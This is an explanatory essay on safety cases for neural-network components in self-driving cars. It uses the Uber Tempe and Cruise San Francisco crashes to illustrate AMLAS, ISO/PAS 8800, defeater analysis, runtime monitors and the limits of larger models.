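The developer first decides what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, then turns this into measurable requirements. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The network must therefore identify people with an accuracy of at least 93%, and the box it draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Because the example concerns crossings, using it as a general requirement would leave out people like Elaine Herzberg, who was well away from any crosswalk.

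The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images come from cameras mounted roughly where the vehicle's own cameras are, and a complete set covers every kind of lighting in the operational design domain (ODD). Balance matters because a network can miss every person pushing a bicycle and still score well if the test set contains few of them. During training, developers record why they chose their model and settings.

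For verification, AMLAS requires data that the development team has not seen, so Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash would probably not qualify. Developers must then test the component inside the whole vehicle, check its assumptions during operation, and repeat the deployment steps for every update.

At this last stage, AMLAS requires the rest of the system to cope with the network's predictable errors. One suggestion is to decide whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several camera frames. If a network is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right 94% of the time. However, errors often persist from frame to frame. Uber's software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

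In another AMLAS example, a network briefly stops detecting a pedestrian, and the system can assume for a few frames that the pedestrian is still there, because people do not disappear. This is the right principle for the San Francisco crash, but a few frames would have been too short. Cruise's software lost continuous track of the pedestrian about two seconds before the taxi hit her, and the taxi began to pull over 1.8 seconds after the impact. The system would have had to assume that she was still nearby for almost four seconds.

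ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers similar steps for AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources developers should use to derive safety requirements for the AI. These include the range of inputs it will receive and any insufficiencies discovered during operation, which should lead to new requirements.

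*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. AMLAS also takes acceptable risk targets as an input. The conversion is difficult. In an invented example, a company accepts one serious collision with a pedestrian per 100 million miles. Over that distance, its cars encounter 50 million pedestrians and must react to 50,000 of them to avoid a serious collision. The system may therefore fail in only one of those 50,000 cases. A detector that missed 7% of those people would fail 3,500 times, so the rest of the system would have to compensate for all but one of the misses.

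### A worked argument with defeaters

Suppose a developer claims that "the system responds safely to people on the road" and supports this with five narrower claims. The table shows whether each one held in the two crashes.

| Supporting claim | Defeater | How the developer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises people early enough to stop | Uber's software never labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian | Testing with people who push or carry things |
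| The software keeps track of people it has detected | Uber's software discarded past positions when a label changed | Analysis of the tracking rules |
| | Cruise's software lost track of a woman after another car hit her | Testing with simulated collisions and dummies |
| The software allows for the paths that people may take | Uber's software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Analysis of the list of goals |
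| | Cruise's software ignored possible collisions between other road users | Analysis of what the planner considers |
| The vehicle brakes as soon as a collision is likely | Uber's ADS waited for one second | Analysis of the braking rules |
| After hitting someone, the vehicle stays still until somebody has located them | Cruise's rules allowed a pull-over after a side impact with a possible person | Analysis of the post-crash rules |
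| | Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Testing with a dummy low in front of the car |
| | Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of a lane | Field monitoring, or a survey of every street |

Reviewers could have found five of the nine defeaters by analysis before any car drove on a public road. This count benefits from hindsight, because in 2017 Uber's tracking rule was one of a great many design decisions. A reviewer can search more systematically by asking, for each rule that uses a network's output, what happens if that output is wrong, changes or disappears. Asking this about tracking leads directly to the positions that Uber's system lost and the pedestrian that Cruise's system lost.

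Only field monitoring can establish how often such errors happen in a particular city. A developer can measure this without waiting for crashes by comparing the path its software predicted for each pedestrian with where that person was two seconds later. The error rate can then serve as a safety performance indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires. Uber's logs from earlier trips on the Tempe route may well have contained such errors.

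### Safety cases for end-to-end driving

A driving system is much harder to analyze when one neural network performs all the driving tasks. Wayve's AV2.0 uses a single network trained on driving data, so a reviewer has no separate tracking rule or list of goals to read.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to this system. The developer must include defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, in the safety case and either answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. The framework divides requirements, testing and operation after launch into 15 stages. Each stage needs ten sub-arguments, covering people, tools, methods, materials and environment, and how the developer measures each of them, so a full case has at least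 150 sub-arguments.

The case study presents evidence on requirements, test staff and procedures after launch. The evidence on staff consists of résumés and competence checks. Good testers are more likely to find faults, but their qualifications do not show that the network recognises a person lying in the road.

Chen and colleagues also replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. Most of the difficulty is in justifying this side claim, because a vehicle can meet every requirement and still drag somebody if the requirements omit people who have just been hit by another car.

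*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers models that combine vision, language and driving, and can follow a passenger's spoken or written instructions. In a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, the paper argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as to reverse when someone is behind it, and accepts safe ones. The safety case covers nine driving situations and applies only to the CARLA simulator. The paper does not measure how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction.

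Yu and colleagues stress that the same instruction can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. "Pull over" is usually safe, but not when a person is under the car. So a claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions still depends on whether the car knows where people are.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles. Its two main concerns are delay and whether the model's values match what people want. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the second in only a few short sections.

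### Monitors and hand-written safety rules

A developer can also add a simpler monitor around a neural network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, which checks an AI component against formal specifications while it runs. If the component fails without reporting an error, the monitor should detect the failure and put the vehicle into a safe state. The safety case can then rely partly on the monitor, whose rules people can read.

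A monitor for Uber's software might have enforced the rule that an object moving steadily towards the car's lane must never be predicted to stay still. This check would not have needed the right label for the object, but it would have needed the past positions that the software discarded. A monitor that uses the same faulty data as the network will often miss the same hazards. If a network misses one hazard in 1,000 and an independent monitor catches 90% of those misses, both miss one hazard in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half because it shares the network's data, both miss one in 2,000.

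The safety argument must also show that moving to the safe state doesn't cause harm. Cruise's pull-over was a hand-written response meant to reduce risk, and so was Uber's one-second delay before braking. If a monitor had detected a fault in Cruise's taxi and ordered it to pull over, the taxi would still have dragged the pedestrian. Hand-written rules are easier to review than a neural network, but they need the same search for defeaters.

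### Whether larger models handle rare cases better

Some developers expect larger models, trained on more varied data, to cope better with situations that engineers did not anticipate. A model that has learned a lot about people and objects in general might recognise someone pushing a bicycle even if its driving data contained few examples. It also does not have to force every object into one of a few labels, as Uber's software did. The Tempe crash gives this argument some support, because the sensors had recorded the pedestrian's movement and the hand-built processing steps failed to use much of that information.

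The evidence for better handling of rare cases is weaker. Yu and colleagues report that models combining vision, language and driving perform well on the CARLA Leaderboard, but this tests them only in simulation, on predefined routes with traffic and weather conditions that somebody chose to include. Yu and colleagues also warn that open-ended language instructions can make the models behave unpredictably and unsafely, so the newer models add hazards that Uber's and Cruise's cars did not have.

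A fair test would give a smaller and a larger model the same rare situations, none of which appeared in either model's training data. If the smaller model fails 2% of them and the larger one 1%, the developer would need about 2,300 encounters per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If such an encounter happens once in 10,000 miles, each model would need about 23 million miles of driving. Developers will therefore have to rely mostly on simulation and staged tests, and show that the simulated people look and move enough like real ones.
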